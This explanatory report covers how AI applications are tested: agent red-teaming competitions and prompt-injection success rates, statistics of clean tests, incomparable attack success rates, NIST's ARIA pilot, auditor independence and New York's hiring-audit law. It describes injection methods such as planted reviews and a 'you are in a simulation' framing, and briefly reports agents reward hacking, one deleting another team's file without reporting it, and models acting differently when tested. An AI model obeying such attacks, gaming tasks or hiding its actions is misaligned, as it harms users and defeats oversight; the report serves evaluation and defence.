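Much more public evidence exists for agents. In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes the 44 simulated situations, which included getting a medical assistant to reveal another patient's records. Of about 1.8 million attempts, more than 62,000 made an agent break its rules. Participants got every model to misbehave in every way tested. Attacks succeeded least often against a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in 1.47% of chats, according to Gray Swan, the security firm that hosted the competition.

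Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks. For forbidden actions, such as an unauthorised purchase, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. Participants could choose their methods, so this wasn't a controlled comparison. It still suggests that Marlow Home's testers should spend at least as much time on planted reviews as on the chat window.

Zou and colleagues turned 4,700 of the successful attacks into a benchmark. Most of the 19 models they tested broke nearly all the rules within ten attempts per rule. Later models resisted better. On a Gray Swan benchmark, 4.7% of single attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but so did 63% of attackers who had 100 tries, as The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported. By July 2026 Anthropic had stopped using the 2025 benchmark because its models had been at or near the top score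 for several releases.

Dziemian and colleagues describe a more recent competition that focused on indirect attacks. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to aim for, information that a real attacker usually wouldn't have.

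One participant attacked agents by telling them they were inside a simulation. With small changes, this approach worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 also succeeded 44–81% of the time on the other models, so switching providers may not protect against a good attack.

A newer benchmark from the same series has 28 harder scenarios. In Anthropic's tests, an attacker with 15 tries had a 2.0% chance of succeeding against Claude Opus 5, compared with 16.5% for Muse Spark and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those tests used attacks collected beforehand, but Anthropic also tested Opus 5 with software whose attacks had been refined against earlier models. In coding tasks, 0.56% of the software's attempts succeeded, but with 200 tries per scenario, it succeeded at least once in 13 of 40 scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Opus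 5.5, reports similar or better results on every prompt injection test, but also finds the model more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

The competitions have continued through 2026, and a three-week bounty now targets agents in the form that customers use, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). That form matters because safeguards around a model can make more difference than the model itself. In Anthropic's tests of browser agents, attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in 71 of 129 scenarios. When one filter checked what the model read and another checked what it was about to do, the attacks succeeded in none. A shop that builds its assistant directly on a provider's model may not get such filters automatically.

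## What test results can and cannot establish

The tester at the fictional shop Marlow Home got the assistant to reveal another customer's address, then did it again in 7 of 20 new conversations. That proved the assistant had a fault, and thousands of correct replies to other customers could not have disproved it. If every attempt had failed, she would have learned much less, because the assistant might still have leaked an address to someone with a trick she hadn't thought of, or in one conversation out of a thousand.

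A single reproducible failure shows that a fault exists. A test without failures only sets an upper limit on how common the fault can be under the test's conditions, and that limit is usually higher than people expect.

### How much a clean test rules out

Suppose an airline's chatbot gives a harmful answer to a share *p* of its customers' questions. A question picked at random then gets an acceptable answer with probability 1 − p. If the tester asks *n* such questions, and each result is independent of the others, the chance that every answer is acceptable is (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one failure is whatever remains:

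chance of seeing a failure = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and 300 questions, this comes to 26%. The tester would probably miss the fault.

The same reasoning works backwards from a clean result. By convention, a clean test rules out a failure rate if a result that good would occur less than 5% of the time at that rate. The highest rate that survives, called the 95% upper bound, is the one for which

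(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If a chatbot gives 300 answers in a test and none are harmful, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 1%. If customers then use it 100,000 times a year, it could give up to 1,000 harmful answers, and the clean test result would still not be especially surprising. The true number may also be zero, because the bound is an upper limit, not an estimate.

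| Tests, all without failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures in 100,000 uses at that rate | Chance of catching a fault that occurs once in 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 9,500 | 3% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 1,500 | 18% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1,000 | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 95% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 | Almost 100% |

IMDA suggests at least 30–50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100–200 for a wider one. Tests of that size are reasonable for finding common faults, but a deployer can't use them to claim that serious errors are rare. The few hundred cases that most testers used in the Singapore pilot have the same limitation. IMDA also advises allowing zero failures in tests for illegal content, but acknowledges that an application that passes may still produce such content in rare cases.

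A failure rate estimated from only a few failures is uncertain too. Three failures in 300 test questions suggest a rate of 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 2.9%. If a second set of 300 questions produces six failures, the airline can't tell whether the chatbot has become worse.

### A published sample size that is too small

The Singapore pilot's final report and the Starter Kit both give a sample size that is wrong by a factor of nine. In a guest article in the AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI writes that catching a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence takes about 10,000 prompts per risk category. IMDA repeats the figure in a footnote to the Starter Kit and refers readers to the pilot report.

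The formula gives a different answer:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 = 0.63

A tester who runs 10,000 prompts therefore has a 63% chance of seeing the fault and a 37% chance of missing it entirely. To reach 99.99%, she needs an n for which 0.9999^n = 0.0001:

n = ln 0.0001 ÷ ln 0.9999 ≈ 92,000

If a product fails on 0.01% of prompts, even a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure takes about 30,000 prompts. The mistaken figure of 10,000 probably comes from dividing 1 by 0.01%, which gives the number of prompts that produce one failure on average. Some tests of 10,000 prompts produce two or three failures, and more than a third produce none.

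Mohiuddin used the number to argue that brute-force testing is impractical, and the correct number strengthens his argument. Marking 92,000 replies by hand, at five minutes each, would take one person nearly four years. The mistake could do harm if a deployer treats 10,000 replies as enough, finds no failures and announces 99.99% confidence that failures are rarer than 1 in 10,000. At the usual 95% confidence, the deployer could claim only that they are rarer than about 3 in 10,000.

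Testers can often find a rare failure faster by looking for it. For example, a chatbot might misstate the refund rule only for passengers who booked through an agent and are travelling with a baby. Questions about that case may make up 1 in 10,000 of the total, but a tester who thinks of asking one will find the fault at once. But she can't calculate from her results how often ordinary customers will run into it.

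### When the arithmetic does not apply

The formulas assume the tests are independent and representative. A language model asked for 300 refund questions may write 100 versions of each of three questions. If the chatbot answers them all correctly, the tester has in effect tested only three questions, and the upper bound on the failure rate after three tests is above 60%. Asking a single question 20 times is still worthwhile because the chatbot's answers vary, but the tester learns nothing about other questions.

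Representative tests resemble real use in their topics, languages and kinds of user. Suppose a tenth of the airline's customers write in Malay. If the tester asked all 300 questions in English, the result puts no limit on the failure rate in Malay. If she asked 30 of them in Malay, the upper bound for Malay speakers is 9.5%, although the bound for all customers is 1%. An airline that wants to claim 1% for both languages needs about 300 tests without a failure in each. Any bad answers that the judge misses raise the true bound.

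Red teamers deliberately break both assumptions. They choose each attack based on how the last one went and concentrate on places where they expect the application to fail. The 7 successes in 20 repeats at Marlow Home show that one attack worked about a third of the time on one version of the assistant. This doesn't mean that a third of conversations leak an address, since an honest customer might never send a message like that.

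Unsuccessful attacks are just as hard to turn into a rate. In Anthropic's tests of browser agents, filters reduced the number of scenarios in which attacks succeeded from 71 of 129 to none. The rule of three would give an upper bound of 2.3% on the success rate, but that bound would apply only to more attacks of the same kind, not to attacks by somebody who had invented a new method or studied the filters.

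A red team that finds nothing can still provide useful evidence by reporting how hard it tried. For example, two specialists who had read the system prompt might spend 60 hours trying to get another customer's address and fail. The same result after one afternoon would be much less useful, so the report should include the hours spent and the testers' level of access.

### Why attack success rates rarely compare

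Red teams often summarise their results as an *attack success rate*. An application with a rate of 2% is not necessarily safer than one with a rate of 64%, because the rate depends on how many tries the testers allow per attack. An attack that works on 2% of tries has a 64% chance (1 − 0.98^50) of succeeding at least once in 50 independent tries, so the same chatbot could have either rate.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons use figures that measure different things. They liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. Enrolling more patients would not fix the mismatch.

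One paper compared two methods of getting Llama 2, an older Meta model, to produce harmful responses, and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. For the method that scored 89%, the researchers generated 392 responses to each harmful request, had a scoring model pick the most promising one, and counted a success if that response was harmful. For the other method, they generated only one response per request. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 of them have a 98% chance of including at least one harmful response. The comparison therefore can't show which method is better.

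Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how often an attacker could succeed just by repeating a request. They took 160 requests from a large comparison of 17 attack methods and sent each one, unaltered, 50 times to a small version of Llama 2, set to vary its answers a lot. For 83% of the requests, at least one response was judged a successful attack. In the original comparison, the best of the 17 methods scored 88% on that model, and most of the others scored below 60%. The two experiments used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but simple repetition seems to have worked about as well as some elaborate attacks.

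A deployer can't convert a one-try success rate into a 50-try rate with the formula alone. The attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try and 63% of the time with 100. If the tries had been independent and equally likely to succeed, the rate with 100 would have been over 99%. The difference is probably because some goals are much easier to reach than others. In an extreme case, if an attack always works on one goal out of 50 and never on the rest, the success rate is 2% whether the attacker tries once or a thousand times. A useful report gives the rate for one try, the rate for a realistic number of tries, and the results for each goal.

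Test results also depend on which requests the testers treat as harmful. In the comparison of 17 methods, the researchers wrote ten requests that were supposed to violate OpenAI's rules on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one clearly did, seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. Another supposedly harmful request asked for tips on using adult dating apps. The comparison counts a model as broken if it answers, although the answer is arguably acceptable. A firm testing an airline chatbot could make the same mistake by counting an answer about how to pack a hunting rifle as a successful attack.

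A judge that makes different errors on two systems can also make their attack success rates look different when they are the same. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks actually succeed half the time on both systems, but the measured rates are 60% and 46%.

Success rates also depend on what counts as an attempt. In its public competitions, Gray Swan counts each user message as one attempt, but some results from the 2025 agent competition were rates per chat. An attack that works on the tenth message is one success in ten if each message counts as an attempt, and one in one if each chat does. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers were often unclear about how they had calculated their rates, and the published code often left out the calculation.

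A deployer can still plan a fair test of whether a repair worked. The tester should use the same goals, number of tries and judge on both versions, and check the judge's errors on each. Comparing reports from two firms is much harder. In the AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, Yifan Jia of AIDX, one of the testing firms in the Singapore pilot, calls for common standards to make results from different tools and vendors comparable. Until such standards exist, a deployer should ask for the full log of attempts so that another tester can recalculate the rate.

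### Giving every model the same test

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, avoids some of these problems by running the same tests on many models. One of its 17 benchmarks measures *reward hacking*, or cheating to complete a task. Gray Swan put 20 models through the same 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each one cheated. It keeps the test items private so they don't end up in the models' training data.

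In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) reports scenarios covering 11 environments, with each variant run five times. In one run, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and filed no report. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

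Chance can't plausibly explain a gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. But GPT-6.2 Sol, another OpenAI model, scored 1.1%, and reliably distinguishing that score from 0.8% would take roughly 16,000 independent runs of each model, probably far more than the benchmark includes. The average also doesn't show where the cheating happens. A score of 4% could mean that a model always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24, or that it cheats once in every 25 runs of each scenario. The difference matters to a deployer whose product resembles the scenario in which the model always cheats.

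The tracker also lists how many attempts an attacker gets. With one attempt, attacks seeking help with chemical weapons got past Gemini 4 Neon's safeguards 5.7% of the time and GPT-6.2 Astra's 1.4% of the time. These figures can be used to compare the two models, but they don't show how well either would withstand someone who keeps trying.

An airline will find the tracker most useful when choosing a model, but the tracker can't replace a test of the finished chatbot. Keeping the items private also makes it hard for outsiders to check whether each supposed case of cheating really is one. Chouldechova and colleagues could do this kind of check on the lists of harmful requests because those lists were published.

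### How NIST's three kinds of test disagreed

NIST's ARIA pilot examined comparability by testing the same applications in three ways. The meal planner's risk score, out of a maximum of 10, was highest on fixed prompts and lowest in ordinary use. The pattern was different for the two other applications NIST reports, a trip planner and an application that discusses television series without giving away the plot.

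| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Ordinary use | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| TV guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with one another, because they did different tasks. But readers can compare the scores for a single application, and each kind of test gave the worst result for a different application. The overall score in each row is the highest of the application's three scores, which is a cautious choice. Averaging them would have given the meal planner 4.16 instead of 6.30.

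The low scores on fixed prompts are weak evidence of safety. The trip planner received five prompts, including questions about travelling to Baltimore with a friend in a wheelchair, and the TV guide received only three, all about the series *Friends*.

Annotators and testers also disagreed about the same kind of test. For ordinary use of the trip planner, trained annotators' judgements gave a risk score of 3.06, while the testers' own impressions gave 1.67. For the TV guide, the testers were harsher, at 5.00 against 3.58. Part of the difference is that the two groups answered different questions. Testers rated such things as whether the information was helpful and satisfying, and a traveller may be satisfied with a route that doesn't exist. Annotators also looked for risks and broken rules.

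Annotators often found it hard to decide whether an application had broken a rule. Across 508 conversations, they recorded 185 violations, 445 cases without one and 111 that they couldn't determine. Excluding the undetermined cases, the violation rate was 29%. It was 18% in a smaller set of judgements that NIST labels "calibrated". NIST counted both releasing forbidden information and withholding permitted information as violations, so the rate doesn't separate leaks from excessive caution.

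In its test tasks, NIST used plot twists to represent private or dangerous information, and allergies and food preferences to represent risks from personalisation, such as harmful bias. This makes the tests cheap and safe to run, but a TV guide relies largely on the model to withhold spoilers, whereas a good clinic protects patients' records with access checks. A poor score for the TV guide would be a reason to examine how an application handles secrets, but a good score wouldn't show that the clinic's records are safe.

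GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* notes that ARIA is not a certification programme. The pilot's scores would be a poor basis for one. When two kinds of test give conflicting results, a deployer should find out why before averaging their scores.

### The charge of "security theater"

Feffer and colleagues found that red teaming exercises differed in their purpose, what the testers attacked, the skills and time available, and what happened to the results. A company that announces it has red teamed its product has therefore told the public very little. The subtitle of their study includes the phrase "security theater", which means a visible precaution that reassures people without protecting them much. They accept that companies may use red teaming well internally, but object to presenting it as a remedy for every risk.

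Red teams have particular trouble with harms that people disagree about, such as stereotyping. Chouldechova and colleagues call these "dissentive risks", a term they take from Feffer and colleagues. Two testers may read the same joke and disagree about whether the attack succeeded. Counting more jokes won't settle that, because the organisation first has to decide what it considers unacceptable.

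*AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, a 2023 policy brief from the research institute Data & Society, argues that red teaming can help find certain flaws but should accompany other ways of holding organisations to account, such as impact assessments and external audits. For example, a red team might show that a benefits chatbot can't be tricked into revealing claimants' records, but it would be unlikely to ask whether the council should have replaced its telephone line with a chatbot.

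One reply is that much red teaming was never meant to measure safety. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize comparisons of success rates, but they value red teaming as an "existence proof" that a system can fail in a certain way. The leaked address at Marlow Home is such a proof. The builder can fix the leak without knowing exactly how often it happens, and the fix protects customers whatever the shop later says about it in public.

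Critics want more detail published about these tests, but a full account of a successful attack can help the next attacker. It is therefore reasonable to withhold the exact messages, at least until the builder has repaired the fault. That risk doesn't justify withholding the scope of the testing, the hours spent or the number of serious findings, which would give outsiders most of what they need to judge the testing.

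The criticism that pre-release testing is just for show is stronger against vague public claims about testing than against testing itself. Whether a particular test was for show depends largely on whether its results could have changed anything, which outsiders usually can't tell. If the launch date was fixed and nobody had time to fix problems, the test was mostly for show, even if the testers were excellent.

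### What a test before launch will miss

Some harms appear only after people have used a product for a while. During a two-week test, a bank manager may read every AI-drafted email with care. Six months later, she may approve 40 a day after a glance because the last thousand were fine. IMDA warns that people reviewing large volumes of output can develop decision fatigue and make lapses. The test measured the drafts and the manager at her most attentive, so it will underestimate how many bad emails reach clients.

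Field testing, ARIA's version of ordinary use, comes closer to showing such effects. NIST designed it to help reveal what people see, and how often and for whom an interaction does good or harm. But in the pilot's questionnaire, people could report only how likely they were to cook the recommended meal, not whether they had cooked it or become ill. To detect longer-term effects, a deployer has to monitor the live product. The AI Verify Foundation suggests looking at where users or reviewers ignore or overrule the output. At the bank, a sudden drop in corrections could mean that the drafts have improved or that the manager has stopped reading them.

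Attackers can also learn from one another. A specialist might need 200 tries to find a message that makes a shop's assistant issue a false refund. Once she posts it online, strangers may need only one or two. The success rate the red team measured before launch then understates the danger, even though the assistant hasn't changed. A red-team result therefore applies only to the methods attackers knew about at the time of the test.

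Models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested and may behave differently when they do.

If the provider changes the model without telling the deployer, the 300 clean answers and the 1% upper bound apply only to the earlier version of the chatbot. IMDA tells deployers to repeat the relevant tests after making improvements, but a deployer that is unaware of a change won't know to retest. Even if the deployer uses a fixed release of the model, the provider may alter the filters or instructions around it, and will probably retire the release eventually.

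Small, regular checks can catch larger changes in a chatbot's accuracy. An airline could take 20 new customer questions a day and have a member of its refund staff mark the chatbot's answers. If an update raised the share of wrong answers to 10%, the first day's check would have an 88% chance of finding at least one. If the share rose only to 1%, the chance would be 18% on the first day and 99.8% over 30 days. At 100,000 uses a year, about 80 customers would have received a wrong answer in those 30 days.

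## How independent a paid tester is, and who checks the testers

A test result is less reliable when the tester is less free to look for faults and report them. A firm that relies on the deployer for its fee, access and next contract may not have much of that freedom.

Suppose a supermarket chain uses software to score job applications and hires a firm to check whether the scores are fair. The firm had no part in building or running the software, so it would have counted as independent in Singapore's pilot. But the supermarket's head of recruitment chose both the software and the firm, and a bad report would embarrass her.

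### What the client controls

| The client's decision | How it can bias the result | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the test | The head of recruitment picks a firm known for gentle reports | Someone with no stake in the product picks the firm |
| How to pay | The firm hopes for more work, or sells the client other services | A fixed fee, due whatever the result, and no other services |
| What to ask | The test compares men and women but ignores age | The tester can add questions, and the report lists what it left out |
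| What the tester sees | The tester gets applications for head-office jobs, but none for jobs in the shops | The tester draws its own sample |
| What the report says | "Serious" becomes "moderate" in the final draft | The client may correct facts but not judgements |
| When the contract ends | The supermarket cancels after the first bad finding | The fee is still due, and the tester may say that the test stopped early |

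Many findings are borderline, and even an honest tester who wants to be hired again may settle most of them in the client's favour. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) cites strong social-science evidence that audits get worse when the audited company chooses and pays the auditor.

It also criticises an audit of Pymetrics, which sells hiring software. The auditors called their method a "cooperative audit" and let Pymetrics help frame the questions. Some cooperation is unavoidable, because the client usually knows best where its product could do harm. The supermarket can reasonably suggest questions, as long as it can't veto the ones the tester chooses.

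A tester can also have a financial reason to find faults, for example if it sells safety filters that would fix them.

Large accounting firms have a different conflict of interest. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to pay for independent audits. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) asks whether PwC or EY would hesitate to criticise Meta's or Google's recommendation systems if it also audited that company's accounts. The concern about incentives is fair, but it isn't evidence that either firm has softened a report.

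### How well the remedies work

Some of the best evidence comes from pollution audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the firms that audited their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that changed this arrangement for some of the factories. The researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy.

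Under the old system, auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Auditors working under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most, but it is good evidence that how a client hires an auditor can change what the auditor reports.

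A fixed fee alone is a weaker remedy. It stops the supermarket from paying more for a good result, but the firm still wants next year's contract. The Digital Services Act bans fees that depend on the result and bars auditors who have recently sold the platform other services related to the matters they audit.

*Rotation* means changing the tester every few years. A tester who stays gets to know the product, which is useful, but also the company's staff, which can make criticism awkward. The Digital Services Act allows ten years in a row, which seems long for software that may change every month. A supermarket that tests once a year could change firms every three years and give the new firm the old logs.

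A tester with *publication rights* can correct a client that misquotes its report. These rights don't help if the tester wrote a lenient report, and a client that fears publicity can hire a firm that doesn't ask for publication rights.

A *conflict declaration* is easy to make, and readers need one, but it doesn't remove the conflict. In a 2005 experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, people estimated the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimate was high. When those advisers had to disclose this, their advice became more biased, and the people they advised didn't discount it enough. Declarations work better if somebody can act on them, for instance by rejecting a tester who built part of the product.

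Letting a regulator or an insurer choose the tester comes closest to the Gujarat experiment. An insurer that has to pay for accidents wants an accurate test. But it cares mainly about harms that lead to claims, and a rejected applicant who never learns why won't file a claim. Few deployers have a regulator or an insurer willing to choose for them. The supermarket's board could choose the tester instead, which would at least take the decision away from the head of recruitment.

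### What New York's bias audits measure

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it every year, and must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The auditor may not have a financial stake in the employer or the outcome, but the employer chooses and pays the auditor.

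The main result is the *impact ratio*, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.50, or 0.8, which just satisfies the four-fifths rule of thumb. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool. The law also requires ratios only for sex, race and ethnicity, not age or disability.

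For tools that give scores, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median. *Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) argues that this can't reliably detect bias. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, which gives an impact ratio of 1. If the supermarket interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 18 of them are men, then men are nine times as likely as women to get an interview, but the audit doesn't detect the difference. Filippi, Zannone and their colleagues worked for Holistic AI, which became one of the most frequent auditors under the law and had to use the measure they criticised.

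Missing data can change the result too. Suppose another 50 people applied in the example with 100 men and 100 women, but didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, it would have advanced 40 of 150 women, and the impact ratio would fall to 0.53. If it advanced them all, the ratio would rise to 1.2. Those are extreme cases, but 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected had applicants whose sex or race was unknown, and in several audits these applicants outnumbered the rest. Where the audits gave enough information to calculate such limits, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. On the milder assumption that applicants with missing data resembled the others, 28% could have been below 0.8.

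The rules also leave many decisions to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that they don't specify how the auditor gets access to the tool, or whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process. Some auditors do more than the law requires. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), written by practising auditors, adds checks on how the employer governs the tool and assesses its risks. But a careful auditor can lose business to one who does only the minimum.

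### How few employers published one

In the autumn of 2023, 155 students searched for audits as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 18 of the 391 employers had published an audit, 13 had posted the notice for candidates, and 11 had done both. The rates were only slightly higher among the 267 employers that had New York vacancies at the time, of which 14 had published an audit and 12 had posted the notice.

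The other employers may not have broken the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Each employer decides whether that describes its own hiring. A supermarket that says its managers give equal weight to the score and the interview needs no audit, even if another supermarket using the same software does. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

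When an employer has published nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it has no such tool, has decided its tool is exempt, or has an audit it prefers to keep private. The researchers call this *null compliance*.

An employer may have financial reasons to keep an audit private. The fine is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. A discrimination case can cost much more, and a published impact ratio of 0.6 would be useful evidence against the employer. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report with impact ratios below 0.8. The auditors also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule, yet only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8. Employers with good results were probably more willing to publish, though the researchers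 could not prove it.

Gerchick and colleagues later spent hundreds of hours searching for every audit published up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies. In this larger collection, 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is closer to the earlier result than it looks, because one audit may contain a dozen ratios and is counted if any of them is below 0.8.

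Some of the audits gave little information about the tool. The law allows invented test data when an employer has too few real applicants, and 16% of the reports used it. In one case the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the result had nothing to do with how the tool treats people. Employers can also share an audit based on pooled data, which may include few or none of their own applicants. One auditor marked tools as "passed" even when it didn't know the sex or race of most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. Employers that published reports for both 2023 and 2024 almost always kept the same auditor.

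### What the official review found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed how the city had enforced the law in its first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The city's consumer and worker protection department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

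The department relied on complaints to discover violations, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Candidates would also rarely have known what to complain about, because an employer that doesn't disclose its tool gives them no sign of it. The department has agreed to most of the recommendations, including handling complaints better and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

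The law may still have had some effect. According to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024), some employers stopped using hiring tools, even though nobody was enforcing the law. Nobody knows whether their candidates were better off, because the law doesn't require audits of human recruiters.

Better auditors would not have fixed most of this, because employers decided whether they needed an audit and, in practice, whether anyone saw the result. If New York had narrowed the definition of who may audit but left employers the same discretion, it would probably have had better audits of the same few companies. A stronger law would cover a tool regardless of how much weight the employer says it gives the score, and would require the auditor to send every report to a public register.

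### Rules and proposals in late 2026

Most of the recent policy on outside testing concerns the companies that build the most powerful models. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, it says that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

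1. Internal controls monitor the models' abilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, counts self-policing among the accord's basic terms.

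Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could keep the promise with a thorough investigation, and another with a narrow review by a firm that had helped design the controls. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), by another auditor, also calls for rules, partly to protect careful firms from cheaper and less careful competitors. Both writers have a commercial interest, since strict entry requirements would favour established firms like theirs. Even so, New York's experience suggests they are right about the missing rules.

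Illinois has gone further than the accord. It is the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026).

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) describes several other proposals that would change who does the testing. One is a market of *independent verification organisations*, which would certify models against particular claims or requirements. If developers could choose among them, they could look for the most lenient. A single national testing body would prevent that, but its mistakes would affect everyone. A government office could approve systems before release. Outside testers could also work inside AI companies, where they would see more but might start to think like the companies' own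 staff.

The Center, a US civil liberties group, sets out eight conditions for effective assessment. It warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important risks, ignore the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It says New York's law was probably too narrow to change how employers behave.

Developers are giving outsiders more access. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, but that people question both the science and the evaluators' independence. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make the results of such access useful. The difference between access and evidence also matters for ordinary deployers. If the supermarket lets a firm see every application and the firm publishes only "we had full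 access and found no major concerns", readers still don't know how the software performed. They need the number of applications, the comparisons, the results and the exclusions.

| Rule | Who has the duty | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Companies that train and deploy frontier models, voluntarily | Review of their safety controls |
| Illinois law | Large frontier developers | Annual audit from 2028 |
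| EU Digital Services Act | Very large online platforms and search engines | Annual audit of compliance with the Act |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies using covered tools | Annual bias audit |

Only the New York law imposes a duty on ordinary deployers, and only for hiring and promotion. None of the four would require an airline to test its refund chatbot or have it tested, though regulators in fields such as banking or medicine may have their own requirements. An audit of the model's developer wouldn't cover the chatbot either.

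### Accreditation, standards and certificates

One way to check testers is *accreditation*, in which a recognised body examines whether a firm is competent and impartial enough to do a certain kind of work. Testing laboratories, for example, can seek accreditation under the international standard ISO/IEC 17025. Accreditation always has a scope, which is the specific work it covers. A laboratory accredited to test network security may know nothing about bias in hiring, so the supermarket should read the scope before relying on the accreditation.

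Accreditors need standards to check testers against, and standards for AI testing are still new. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are writing a series, ISO/IEC 42119, whose part on red teaming was still in draft in 2025. A common standard could make different firms' results easier to compare, but it can't ensure that testers are imaginative.

*Certification* applies to the client, not the tester. An organisation can get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. The certificate means an auditor found a working system for managing AI, with policies, risk assessments and people responsible for them, but it doesn't mean any particular product is accurate, fair or secure. A companion standard from 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that issue these certificates.

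The supermarket could qualify for the certificate by having a written procedure for annual bias tests, a manager in charge of it and a record of every meeting. Its software might still give women lower scores if the annual test used the wrong comparison. The certificate might also cover only the department that builds the supermarket's shopping app. A buyer should ask which activities the certificate covers, and ask separately for test results on the product.

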